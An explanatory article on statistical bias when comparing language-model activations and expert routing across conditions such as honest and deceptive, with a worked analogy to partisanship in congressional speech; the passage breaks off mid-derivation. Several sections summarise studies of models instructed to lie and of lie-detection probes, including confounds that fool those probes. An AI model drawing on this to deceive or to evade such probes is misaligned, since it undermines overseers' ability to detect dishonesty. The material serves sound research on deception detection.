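# Finite-sample errors when comparing a language model's internal activations across behavioural conditions

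## What is compared when researchers look for a difference inside a model

A language model computes many intermediate numbers as it turns a prompt into an answer, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can record them. A common way to study a behaviour such as lying is to record these numbers under two behavioural conditions and measure how far apart the two sets are. The conditions are groups of prompts or responses defined by behaviour, such as honest and deceptive, or safe and unsafe. Researchers usually plot the distance at each layer of the model, and they usually interpret a rise in the curve as a sign that the model processes deception or harm differently there.

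The distance between activations recorded under two conditions sometimes reflects the behaviour being studied. But the distance between two finite sets of recordings is above zero even when there is no underlying difference between the conditions, and it can also be large because of a difference that has little to do with the behaviour.

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, drew charts of this kind for two openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They had each model judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive activations diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral ones stayed close throughout. The paper presents these shifts as "signatures of deception". *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign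 and Harmful Prompts* (2026) makes a similar comparison between benign and harmful prompts and reports a much smaller gap.

### What gets recorded

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B), and at every layer the model holds a vector of a few thousand numbers for that token, called the activation. Each layer adds an update to a running sum, called the residual stream, rather than replacing the vector it receives, and the model computes its next token from the final state of that sum (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026, *The Expert Strikes Back*).

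In an ordinary model, every token goes through the same weights. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Mixtral has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is sparser and uses about 6% of its experts per token.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that individual features match things a person could name. The SAEs that Long and colleagues used have 16,384 features per layer for Gemma and about 128,000 for Llama.

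A probe is a simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a label such as "true" or "false" from activations. If it works on examples held back from training, the activations contain enough information to recover the label, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

One of two ways to compare conditions is to keep the vectors, treat each condition as a cloud of points, and measure the distance between the clouds. Long and colleagues took one vector per prompt, at the last token before the answer, averaged the SAE features within each condition, and then computed the length of the difference between the two averages.

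The other way is to sort the recordings into K categories and compare the share in each. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are ready-made categories. Researchers count how often the router picks each expert in a layer, then divide by the total to get a routing distribution. Categories can also be kinds of token. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into clusters, from 10 at the coarsest to 5,000 at the finest, and examined which clusters each expert handled.

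Researchers can also average the router's weights instead of using counts. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* because distributions built from counts were sharper and varied more. They averaged over all the tokens in a passage, rather than using only the last one, because routing changes a lot from one token to the next. Choices like these determine how much data each point on the chart is based on, but readers can't see them in the curve.

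### Entropy and divergence on three experts

The standard measures for comparing distributions start from entropy. If an outcome has probability $p$, its surprise is $-\ln p$, so rare outcomes surprise more. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H(P) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero when one expert takes every token and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when the router spreads tokens evenly. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the extra surprise that comes from expecting $Q$ when the outcomes really follow $P$:

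$$D(P\|Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the answer. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes that asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\|M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\|M)$$

Take an invented layer with three experts, and suppose an analyst records twenty routing choices in each condition.

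| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, number of choices | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Deceptive, number of choices | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Honest share, $P$ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Deceptive share, $Q$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average, $M$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Expert 1 has the same share everywhere, so it contributes $\ln 1 = 0$. An expert with no tokens contributes nothing to its own condition's sum either, by the convention that $0 \ln 0 = 0$. That leaves

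$$D(P\|M) = 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = -0.0863 + 0.1386 = 0.0523$$

$$D(Q\|M) = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} = 0.1116$$

and the JSD is half their sum, 0.082 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives 0.118 bits.

The JSD can be computed more quickly as the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies, a formula given in *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016), an astronomy paper. Here that is $0.9433 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1.0297 + 0.6931)$, the same 0.082 nats. The paper also links the JSD to mutual information, which makes the number easier to interpret. If someone picks one of the two conditions by a coin toss and reveals a single routing choice from it, that choice provides on average 0.118 of the 1 bit needed to identify the condition.

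Some published charts show a transformed version of this quantity. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports its square root, which for the three experts would be 0.29. Bandarkar and colleagues rescale the JSD by entropy, because entropy falls from layer to layer and would otherwise distort comparisons between layers. Readers can therefore learn little by comparing the heights of curves from different papers.

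### Empty categories

The calculation above treated the observed shares as if they were the true probabilities. Statisticians call the result a plug-in estimate, and it can fail badly for KL divergence. The router sent four tokens to expert 3 in the honest condition and none in the deceptive condition, so $D(P\|Q)$ contains the term $0.2 \ln(0.2/0)$, which is infinite. The estimate is infinite whether the router never uses expert 3 under deception or uses it one time in thirty and the twenty observed choices happened to miss it.

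Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, point out that this makes the bias of the plug-in estimate infinite too, since any sample has some chance of leaving a category empty. They add a constant $c$ to every count in the second sample before computing shares. This fixes the problem, but the estimate then depends on $c$. In the example, $c = 1$ gives a divergence of 0.19 and $c = 0.1$ gives 0.59. They also prove that if there is no limit on how small the probabilities in $Q$ may be, no estimator has a bounded worst-case error, because a category too rare to show up in the sample can still dominate the true divergence.

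Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is bounded because it compares each distribution, $P$ and $Q$, with their average, $M$. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gives the proof. $M$ is never less than half of $P$, so the ratio $P/M$ never exceeds 2 and no logarithm in the sum exceeds $\ln 2$. The same holds for $Q$. JSD therefore stays between 0 and $\ln 2$ (0.693 nats, or 1 bit). *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) notes that the upper bound holds even when the two distributions cover different categories.

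This is a good reason to prefer JSD, but an infinite KL divergence is at least a sign that the data are thin. JSD gives an ordinary-looking number even with twenty tokens, yet moving a single deceptive choice from expert 2 to expert 3 lowers it from 0.082 to 0.032.

### Three ways to be misled

Finite-sample bias is the gap between the true value and the average result of repeating a study many times with fresh prompts. Plug-in JSD is biased upwards. Chance pushes the two sets of shares apart a little, and since a divergence can't go below zero, there are no negative errors to cancel the positive ones when the true difference is zero. Herbst and colleagues give this as the reason that an expert with few tokens can look specialised when it isn't. The bias grows with the number of categories and shrinks with the number of observations. Shuffling the condition labels gives a rough estimate of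 its size in a particular dataset.

Variance is the scatter of those repeated results around their own average. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two models, a "Liar" that gives hostile answers and a "Fanatic", with a baseline model. At layer 31, the distance from the baseline's activations is 13.66 for the Liar and 21.95 for the Fanatic, and the paper concludes that the Fanatic has "fundamentally restructured its internal representations". Each distance is an average over five prompts, so one unusual prompt counts for a fifth of it, and the gap between the two models could be quite different with five other prompts.

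A common mistake is to assume that averaging many estimates removes their bias as well as their variance. If an analyst computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each of a thousand short prompts and averages the results, the random scatter largely cancels and the mean is very stable. But each estimate tends to be too high, so the mean is too high as well. Using more data for each estimate reduces this bias.

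Given that, both errors do fade. For their repaired KL estimate, Bu and colleagues show that once the samples are large enough, the worst-case squared error grows and shrinks in step with

$$\left(\frac{K}{m} + \frac{K f}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{\ln^2 f}{m} + \frac{f}{n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the two sample sizes and $f$ is a cap on how many times larger a probability in $P$ may be than its counterpart in $Q$. The squared bracket is the bias and the rest is variance. Every term has a sample size underneath, so all of them go to zero as data accumulate. Only the bias has the number of categories on top.

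Confounding is a different kind of error, and collecting more data does not reduce it. The measured difference is real but comes from something other than the behaviour, such as topic, length or wording. For example, Bandarkar and colleagues found that translating a text out of English alone shifts its routing, most of all in the first and last layers, and that medical or mathematical text is routed differently from general text mainly in the middle layers. If a study's harmful prompts included more medical questions than its benign ones, it could find a larger routing difference in the middle layers for that reason alone.

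*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded either as a helpful assistant or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the older lie-detection probes separated true answers from false ones well in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.) But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting which prompt was used.

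von Klinski and colleagues then placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. A probe built from contrasting honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.86 to 0.44, and one that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. The prompt may not account for the whole drop, since in the new arrangement the true answer is also the less likely one and the one that disobeys the persona instruction. A probe trained on true and false replies to identical prompts hardly moved (0.91 to 0.90).

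A larger sample can't separate two variables that always match in the data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this with a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the answer the game calls for, so a probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, as though the model had hidden or inverted the truth. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the true bit could still be read from them. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

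Jayabahu found a related problem when comparing 14 system prompts on a model whose weights were unchanged. Rival scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 when the probe was retrained for each prompt, but only from 0.875 to 1.000 when a single probe was trained on a reference prompt and kept fixed. Most of the apparent difference between prompts came from retraining the probe.

Even when a study varies its wording carefully, the difference it finds may not be specific to the behaviour it set out to study. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared Llama-3.1-8B under honest and lying instructions, using 156 phrasings of the instruction to lie. In the early layers, the direction separating true from false statements was nearly the same in both conditions. The two directions diverged from about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the late layers. Yang and colleagues also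 gave the model a spatial puzzle that involved no lying, in which it had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's point of view. The left-right direction turned in the same way, so such a turn alone does not identify deception.

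## Two samples with no real difference between them

Suppose a layer has 128 experts, and its router uses all of them equally often whether the model is honest or deceptive. An analyst records 200 tokens from honest answers and 200 from deceptive ones, notes which single expert handles each token, and computes the JSD between the two distributions of tokens across experts. The true JSD is zero, but the analyst will get about 0.195 nats, give or take 0.02, which is 28% of the highest value a JSD can reach (0.693).

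A JSD of 0.195 nats would be a large difference if it were real. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* that $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ divided by the JSD in nats gives a number of independent observations that is enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them, with error rate $\epsilon$. At 0.195 nats, 24 tokens would be enough to identify the condition with a 1% chance of error. But the two distributions in the constructed case are the same, so no number of tokens is enough.

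### Where the excess comes from

The average is 1.56 tokens per expert in a sample of 200, but each expert receives a whole number of tokens. Some get none and some get four, and these are rarely the same experts in both samples. Every such mismatch increases the JSD between the conditions, even when the conditions don't differ.

Three steps turn this into a formula. Write $p_i$ for the true share of expert $i$, $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ for its observed shares in the two samples, $d_i$ for the gap between them and $m_i$ for their average. Then $\hat p_i = m_i + d_i/2$ and $\hat q_i = m_i - d_i/2$, and expert $i$ adds this much to the JSD:

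$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_i + \tfrac{d_i}{2}\right)\ln\left(1+\frac{d_i}{2m_i}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(m_i - \tfrac{d_i}{2}\right)\ln\left(1-\frac{d_i}{2m_i}\right)$$

The first step is to simplify the logarithms. For small $x$, $\ln(1+x)$ is close to $x - x^2/2$. After this substitution the terms in $d_i$ cancel, since one sample's surplus is the other's deficit, and the terms in $d_i^2$ remain. With enough tokens $m_i$ is also close to $p_i$, so

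$$\mathrm{JSD} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{(\hat p_i - \hat q_i)^2}{p_i}$$

Every term is a square, so a gap in either direction pushes the total up.

The second step is to find the average of those squares. If each of $n_1$ tokens goes to expert $i$ independently with probability $p_i$, the observed share has a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of $p_i(1-p_i)/n_1$. The share in the other sample has the same mean and a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)/n_2$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the average squared gap between the two shares is $p_i(1-p_i)(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$.

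The third step is to divide by $p_i$ and add up the experts. Each contributes $1-p_i$, and because the shares sum to 1 the total is $K-1$:

$$\text{average JSD} \approx \frac{K-1}{8}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

This result depends on the number of categories and the number of tokens, but not on the experts' individual shares. A rare expert's share varies less in absolute terms than a popular expert's, but the JSD divides by the share, so the two effects nearly cancel.

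The same result follows from entropy. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reviews the classical finding that the plug-in entropy of $n$ observations is on average too low, by about $(K-1)/2n$ nats. A small sample misses some outcomes and repeats others, so it looks more concentrated than its source. In the paper's simulations of uniform distributions with 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 outcomes, the shortfall at moderate sample sizes grew with the number of outcomes. The JSD is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. With equal samples, the average distribution rests on $2n$ tokens, so its entropy is too low by only $(K-1)/4n$, while the average of the two entropies is too low by $(K-1)/2n$. The JSD is therefore too high by $(K-1)/4n$, which matches the formula when $n_1 = n_2 = n$.

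The scatter around this average is small. The JSD is roughly a sum of $K-1$ independent squares, so its standard deviation grows only with the square root of $K$, while its mean grows with $K$ itself. For 128 experts and 200 tokens in each sample, the standard deviation is about 0.02. *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues, 2002) derives approximations for the mean, variance and distribution of the JSD in random sequences, as part of a method for dividing DNA into uniform stretches. Because the scatter is small, an analyst who repeated the honest-deceptive comparison on fresh prompts would get a value near 0.195 again, and could easily take the agreement as confirmation of a real difference.

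### How far the formula can be trusted

For 200 tokens a side the formula gives $\tfrac{127}{8} \times 0.01 = 0.159$ nats, which is lower than the 0.195 stated at the start. The higher figure comes from an exact calculation. *Nonparametric likelihood-free inference with Jensen-Shannon divergence for simulator-based models with categorical output* (2022) computes the average JSD by summing over every possible count, weighted by its binomial probability, with one of the two samples held fixed. When both samples are random and routing is even, the same approach reduces to

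$$\text{average JSD} = \ln 2 + \mathbb{E}[\ln(1+A)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln(1+B)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $A$ is the number of tokens that one given expert receives out of $n-1$, and $B$ is the number it receives out of $2n-1$. The table compares the two calculations, in nats.

| Tokens a side | 8 experts, formula | 8 experts, exact | 128 experts, formula | 128 experts, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
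| 20 | 0.088 | 0.106 | 1.588 | 0.594 |
| 50 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.635 | 0.477 |
| 200 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.159 | 0.195 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

With eight experts, 200 tokens per side are plenty for most purposes. With 128 experts, the same number produces a false difference about twenty times as large, and reducing that difference to 2% of the ceiling takes 2,000 tokens per side.

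The formula is too low at 200 tokens because the approximation to the logarithm leaves out further positive terms. Below 46 tokens it gives impossible values, above $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, while the true average levels off. With one token in each sample, the two tokens go to different experts 127 times out of 128, and the JSD is then exactly $\ln 2$. The true average is therefore 0.688, but the formula gives 31.75. As a rule of thumb, the formula is about 6% too low when each sample has an average of five tokens per expert (640 tokens for 128 experts), and the error shrinks as the samples grow.

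Most of the false difference at 200 tokens comes from empty categories. *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021) bounds the error of plug-in divergences by treating the categories that a sample contains separately from those it misses, and the same split is useful here. Each expert has a 21% chance of receiving none of the 200 tokens, so each sample misses about 27 of the 128 experts. On average, 21% of the tokens in one sample therefore belong to experts that are absent from the other. Those tokens contribute at the maximum rate of $\ln 2$, which gives 0.144 nats, about three quarters of the 0.195.

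*A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* takes the square root of the JSD because the root is a true metric, which means, among other things, that the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. But taking the root makes small values larger. The 0.195 nats becomes 0.44, and with 2,000 tokens a side the 0.016 becomes 0.13, where the maximum is 0.83. Ten times as much data reduces the false distance by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 12 for the false divergence.

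### Uneven routing and long tails

Real routers don't use all experts equally. The formula is accurate only when every expert receives a reasonable number of tokens, so it misses the effect of this imbalance and gives the same value as for equal use. In a layer where eight experts handle 90% of the tokens and the other 120 share the rest, the exact average at 200 tokens a side is about 0.07 nats, compared with 0.195 for the even layer. The average is lower because most of the rare experts appear in neither sample and so add nothing.

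The bias can change the shape of a layer-by-layer divergence curve as well as raise it. Bandarkar and colleagues found that routing entropy falls with depth, so a curve computed from counts could slope downwards even if the two conditions had identical routing at every layer.

When the categories are words, there may be no sample size at which all of them have appeared. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) studied this case in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the $r$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ a little above 1. Longer texts keep adding new words, so the effective $K$ grows with $n$. The bias of the JSD then shrinks as $n^{-1+1/\gamma}$ rather than $1/n$. For $\gamma = 3/2$, ten times as much text only about halves the bias.

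Gerlach and colleagues checked this by drawing pairs of samples from a single distribution, 1,000 times for each setting. For a distribution with a short tail, two samples of about 100,000 draws differed on average by about a thousandth of the maximum JSD. For English word frequencies, samples of that size differed by about a tenth of the maximum. They also tried three more elaborate entropy estimators, which lowered the bias, but it generally still shrank at the slower rate. In a comparison of English from different years, with about a billion words from each year, sampling error still made up roughly 10% of the measured divergence.

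The bias is less of a problem for experts than for words, because a layer has a fixed number of experts and the bias again falls as $1/n$ once each has received several tokens. An analysis that sorts tokens into thousands of kinds may be closer to the word case. Gerlach and colleagues suggest a variant of the JSD that gives common words more weight, and its bias falls as $1/n$ however heavy the tail of the word distribution.

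### Routers that pick several experts

When the router picks several experts per token, as in Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128), the same text provides more choices to count, and the bias is much smaller.

The derivation changes only at its second step. Suppose the router picks $k$ different experts for each token, and the analyst divides each expert's count by the total number of choices, $nk$. The shares still sum to 1, so the probability that a given token goes to expert $i$ is now $kp_i$. The count over $n$ tokens has a variance of $n \cdot kp_i(1-kp_i)$. Dividing by $(nk)^2$ gives the variance of the share, $p_i(1-kp_i)/(nk)$. Dividing again by $p_i$, as in the third step, leaves $(1-kp_i)/k$ for each expert, apart from the factor of $1/n$. Over all $K$ experts this adds up to $(K-k)/k$:

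$$\text{average JSD} \approx \frac{K-k}{8k}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)$$

With $k=1$ this is the earlier formula. With $k=K$ it is zero, as it should be, because a router that always uses every expert makes the same selection in both samples. For 8 experts out of 128 and 200 tokens a side, it gives $\tfrac{15}{8} \times 0.01 = 0.019$ nats, about an eighth of the 0.159 that the earlier formula gave for one expert per token. The approximation is also more reliable here, because the expected number of times each expert is chosen is now 12.5 per sample. For a model like Mixtral, with 2 experts out of 8, the same number of tokens gives 0.004 nats.

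This result holds even if the router tends to pick certain experts together, because the sum uses each expert's variance separately. However, the formula assumes that tokens are independent. Neighbouring tokens in a prompt tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them carry less information than 200 independent tokens would.

Some studies average the router's probabilities instead of counting the experts it selects. The same reasoning applies, with $\sum_i v_i/p_i$ in place of $K-1$, where $v_i$ is the variance across tokens of the probability given to expert $i$. A probability between 0 and 1 varies at most as much as a yes-or-no choice with the same average, so this sum is at most $K-1$. If the router gives nearly the same probabilities to every token, the bias is close to zero. If it gives nearly all the probability to one expert for each token, but that expert changes from token to token,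 the bias is close to that of counts. The number of experts is no longer enough to estimate the bias, and a reader would also need $v_i$.

Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, use averages of this kind to compare routing in different languages. They average the router's probabilities over the tokens of each response, compute a JSD for each pair of parallel responses, and then average over the pairs. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, correct answers to the same mathematics problems in English, Chinese and Spanish have almost the same routing distribution over a shared set of experts, with divergences of only 0.0023 to 0.0033. Counts over eight experts, one per token, would produce 0.0023 nats by chance with about 760 tokens a side. Any bias would make the languages look less alike, so it can't account for the similarity. It would matter more in a study that interpreted differences of that size.

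### Conditions of different length

Behavioural conditions often differ in how much text they produce. A refusal may be two sentences long where a helpful answer fills a page. Suppose an analyst has 2,000 tokens of ordinary answers and compares them with two other groups: 2,000 tokens of detailed stories and 200 tokens of refusals. Suppose also that routing is the same in all three, with one expert out of 128 per token. The formula gives

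$$\frac{127}{8}\left(\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{2000}\right) = 0.016 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{127}{8}\left(\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{200}\right) = 0.087$$

The refusals seem to differ from ordinary answers more than five times as much as the stories do, but only because they are shorter. Collecting more ordinary answers would barely help, because the smaller sample dominates the sum. Even with an unlimited number, the second figure would still be 0.079.

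Shade and Altmann (2023), in *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, get a different result for unequal lengths. They keep one text at a fixed length and make the other $h$ times as long. In the simplest version of their formula, the bias falls until $h$ is about 2.4 and then rises, whereas in the formula above it never rises when one sample grows. The results differ because Shade and Altmann treat the average distribution $M$ as a single sample containing all the tokens of both texts, which is right when the lengths are equal. But the ordinary JSD gives each text half the weight whatever its length, so sampling error in the shorter text still affects $M$ however long the other text becomes. As the longer text grows without limit, the bias given by their formula approaches twice its actual size.

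Their experimental results are more reassuring. They used the JSD to judge whether two books had the same author, subject or period, and its accuracy hardly changed as one text grew longer than the other. But the shorter text had 10,000 words, and the task only required ranking pairs of books. Sample-size effects are a greater risk for a study that interprets the height of a curve.

One of the two obvious ways to deal with unequal lengths is to weight each condition by its share of the tokens, both in $M$ and in the average of the two entropies. The bias is then about $(K-1)/(2(n_1+n_2))$, which depends on the two lengths only through their total. For the refusals, this reduces the bias from 0.087 to 0.029. But as Gerlach and colleagues point out, each set of weights defines a different measure, so comparisons with different length ratios are no longer on the same scale. With 2,000 tokens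 against 200, for example, the highest possible value drops from 0.693 to 0.305. Shade and Altmann found that the JSD did worse with these weights on all three of their tasks. They suggest this is because the weighted value approaches zero when one text is much longer, however different the words are.

The other way is to cut every condition down to the length of the shortest. If the analyst keeps 200 tokens from each group, the stories and the refusals both have an expected divergence of 0.195 from the ordinary answers (by the exact calculation), so the comparison between them is fair. However, the bias is larger in both, and the added noise makes a real difference harder to detect.

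### Adding a constant to every count

Code that computes divergences often adds a tiny number such as $10^{-12}$ to every share to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. This doesn't reduce the bias. The 0.195 comes from tokens landing unevenly across experts, and the addition barely changes the shares of an expert that has no tokens in one sample and three in the other.

A larger constant lowers the bias. Adding $c$ to every count makes each share $(\text{count} + c)/(n + cK)$, a blend of the observed share and the even share $1/K$. With $c=1$, $n=200$ tokens and $K=128$ experts, the added counts make up 128 of the total of 328, so the gap between the two samples shrinks to $200/328$, or 61%, of what it was. Since the JSD depends on the square of the gap, the false difference falls from 0.195 to about 0.06.

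Adding a constant to every count also shrinks a real difference. Suppose half of the experts are used three times as often in the honest condition as in the deceptive one, and the other half show the reverse. The true JSD is 0.131 nats. If the observed shares matched the true ones exactly, adding 1 to every count would lower this to 0.047, and adding 10 would lower it to 0.002. The additions move the curve closer to zero but don't help the analyst tell a real difference from an accidental one, because they reduce both.

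Smoothing can even create a difference when the conditions have responses of unequal length. Adding 1 to every count moves a 200-token sample 39% of the way towards even routing, but a 2,000-token sample only 6% of the way. If both conditions favour the same half of the experts three to one, this creates a modest gap of about 0.004 nats, on top of whatever chance contributes. The effect always makes the condition with shorter responses appear to use its experts more evenly.

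## Party differences in congressional speech, and the test of shuffled labels

Economists encountered the same bias when measuring how differently Republicans and Democrats speak in the US Congress. *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) compares the two parties' speeches from 1873 to 2016. This problem has the same structure as comparing routing distributions, with the parties corresponding to the behavioural conditions, the phrases to the experts, and the speakers to the prompts.

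The text came from the *Congressional Record*, a nearly verbatim account of what members say on the floor. Gentzkow and colleagues removed very common words and procedural language, reduced the remaining words to their stems, and counted how often each member used each two-word phrase, such as "death tax". After they dropped the rarest phrases, 508,352 remained, which 7,732 speakers had used a total of 287 million times.

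That is about 565 uses per phrase, but they wanted a separate estimate for each two-year Congress, and each Congress has much less data. *Supplement to Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, 2019) lists the counts. The 359 speakers in 1873–74 used 210,289 different phrases about a million times in total, or roughly five times per phrase. Democrats accounted for only 280,000 of those uses.

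### How much one phrase reveals

Imagine an observer who knows exactly how often each party uses each phrase, but has no idea which party a speaker belongs to. The observer hears one phrase. If Republicans use phrase $j$ with probability $q^R_j$ and Democrats with probability $q^D_j$, the chance that the speaker is a Republican is

$$\rho_j = \frac{q^R_j}{q^R_j + q^D_j}$$

Gentzkow and colleagues define partisanship as the probability that this observer assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

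$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q^R_j\,\rho_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q^D_j\,(1-\rho_j)$$

$\pi$ is ½ when the parties speak identically and 1 when they share no phrases. For the three-expert layer in the earlier JSD example, $\pi$ is 0.5625. Replacing $\pi$ with the mutual information between party and phrase gives much the same history. For two equally weighted groups, this mutual information is the JSD.

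The plug-in estimate of $\pi$ is too high because each chance error enters the formula twice. Suppose a phrase occurs only once in a Congress, and the speaker happens to be a Republican. The estimate of $q^R_j$ is then probably too high, and the estimate of $\rho_j$ is 1, as if only Republicans could say it. The formula multiplies the two estimates, so the errors reinforce each other.

A little algebra shows how large the effect is. The definition of $\pi$ is equivalent to

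$$\pi = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_j \frac{(q^R_j - q^D_j)^2}{q^R_j + q^D_j}$$

which contains the same squared gaps as the approximation to the JSD. If someone dealt all $N$ phrase uses in a Congress at random into two equal piles, the plug-in estimate would average exactly $\tfrac{1}{2} + (K-1)/(2(N-1))$, where $K$ is the number of different phrases. The supplement's counts give these values:

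| Congress | Different phrases, $K$ | Total uses, $N$ | Average estimate with no party difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43rd (1873–74) | 210,289 | 1,031,071 | 0.602 |
| 80th (1947–48) | 368,380 | 2,865,777 | 0.564 |
| 110th (2007–08) | 430,383 | 6,976,124 | 0.531 |
| 114th (2015–16) | 369,185 | 3,541,184 | 0.552 |

Members of Congress talked far more in 2007 than in 1873, so the bias fell by about two thirds. An analyst who plotted the plug-in estimate could easily conclude that the parties differed more in their speech in the 1870s. The real bias is probably larger than the table shows, because speakers repeat favourite phrases, and repeated uses provide less information than independent ones.

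### Parties assigned at random

To see the bias in their data, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned each speaker a party at random and recalculated the whole series. Each speaker's chance of being assigned to the Republicans matched the average share of Republicans in the Congresses in which that speaker served. Randomly assigned parties are unrelated to speech, so the true value of $\pi$ is exactly ½ in every Congress, and any average excess over ½ is bias.

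When speakers were assigned parties at random, the plug-in estimate stayed far above ½. Its ups and downs also closely followed those of the series with real parties, so most of the apparent change in partisanship over time came from the bias. Taken at face value, the uncorrected series implied that language had been much more partisan in the past and that the recent rise was small. Gentzkow and colleagues got a similar curve from simulated data in which the parties' phrase frequencies never changed and only the amount of speech followed the historical record.

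They found the same fault in an index that Jensen and colleagues published in 2012, which used correlations between phrases and party labels. That index had suggested that polarisation was at least as high in earlier periods as in recent years. When they assigned parties at random, the index was still well above zero, and it drifted down over the early decades just as the real series did. Measuring how well a classifier predicts party doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In 2018, Peterson and Spirling used this method on speeches in the British House of Commons, and their own randomisation tests showed partisanship that varied over time even in fictitious data where speech was unrelated to party.

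Dropping rare phrases lowers the bias, but a severe bias that varied over time remained even after Gentzkow and colleagues excluded 99% of phrases. The least common of the remaining phrases was used between 40 and 192 times, depending on the Congress.

### The leave-out estimator

Gentzkow and colleagues' simpler correction uses different speakers to estimate the two quantities that the formula multiplies. It works as follows:

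1. Set one speaker aside.
2. Estimate $\rho_j$ for each phrase from everyone else's speech, skipping any phrase that only one person used.
3. Average those values over the phrases that the absent speaker used, giving more weight to the ones used more often. For a Democrat, average $1-\rho_j$ instead.
4. Repeat this for every speaker, average the results within each party, and then average the two parties.

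Suppose, for example, that only two people use a phrase, equally often, and a coin toss decides each one's party. If both land in the same party, the phrase looks like perfect evidence of party and scores 1 under either method. If they land in different parties, the plug-in method scores it ½, because the parties use it equally. The leave-out method scores it 0, because setting aside either person leaves only a user from the other party. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the plug-in score averages ¾ and the leave-out score averages ½, which is the correct value for a phrase unrelated to party.

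A small bias remains because $\rho_j$ is a ratio, and the average of an estimated ratio generally differs from the true ratio. This bias hardly mattered in practice, because the leave-out series stayed close to ½ throughout when parties were assigned at random. The method's main limitation is that it can't adjust for other differences between speakers, such as the part of the country they represent.

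### The penalised estimator

Gentzkow and colleagues preferred a second correction, which fits a statistical model of how speakers choose phrases. Within one Congress, the chance that speaker $i$ picks phrase $j$ is proportional to $e^{u_{ij}}$, where

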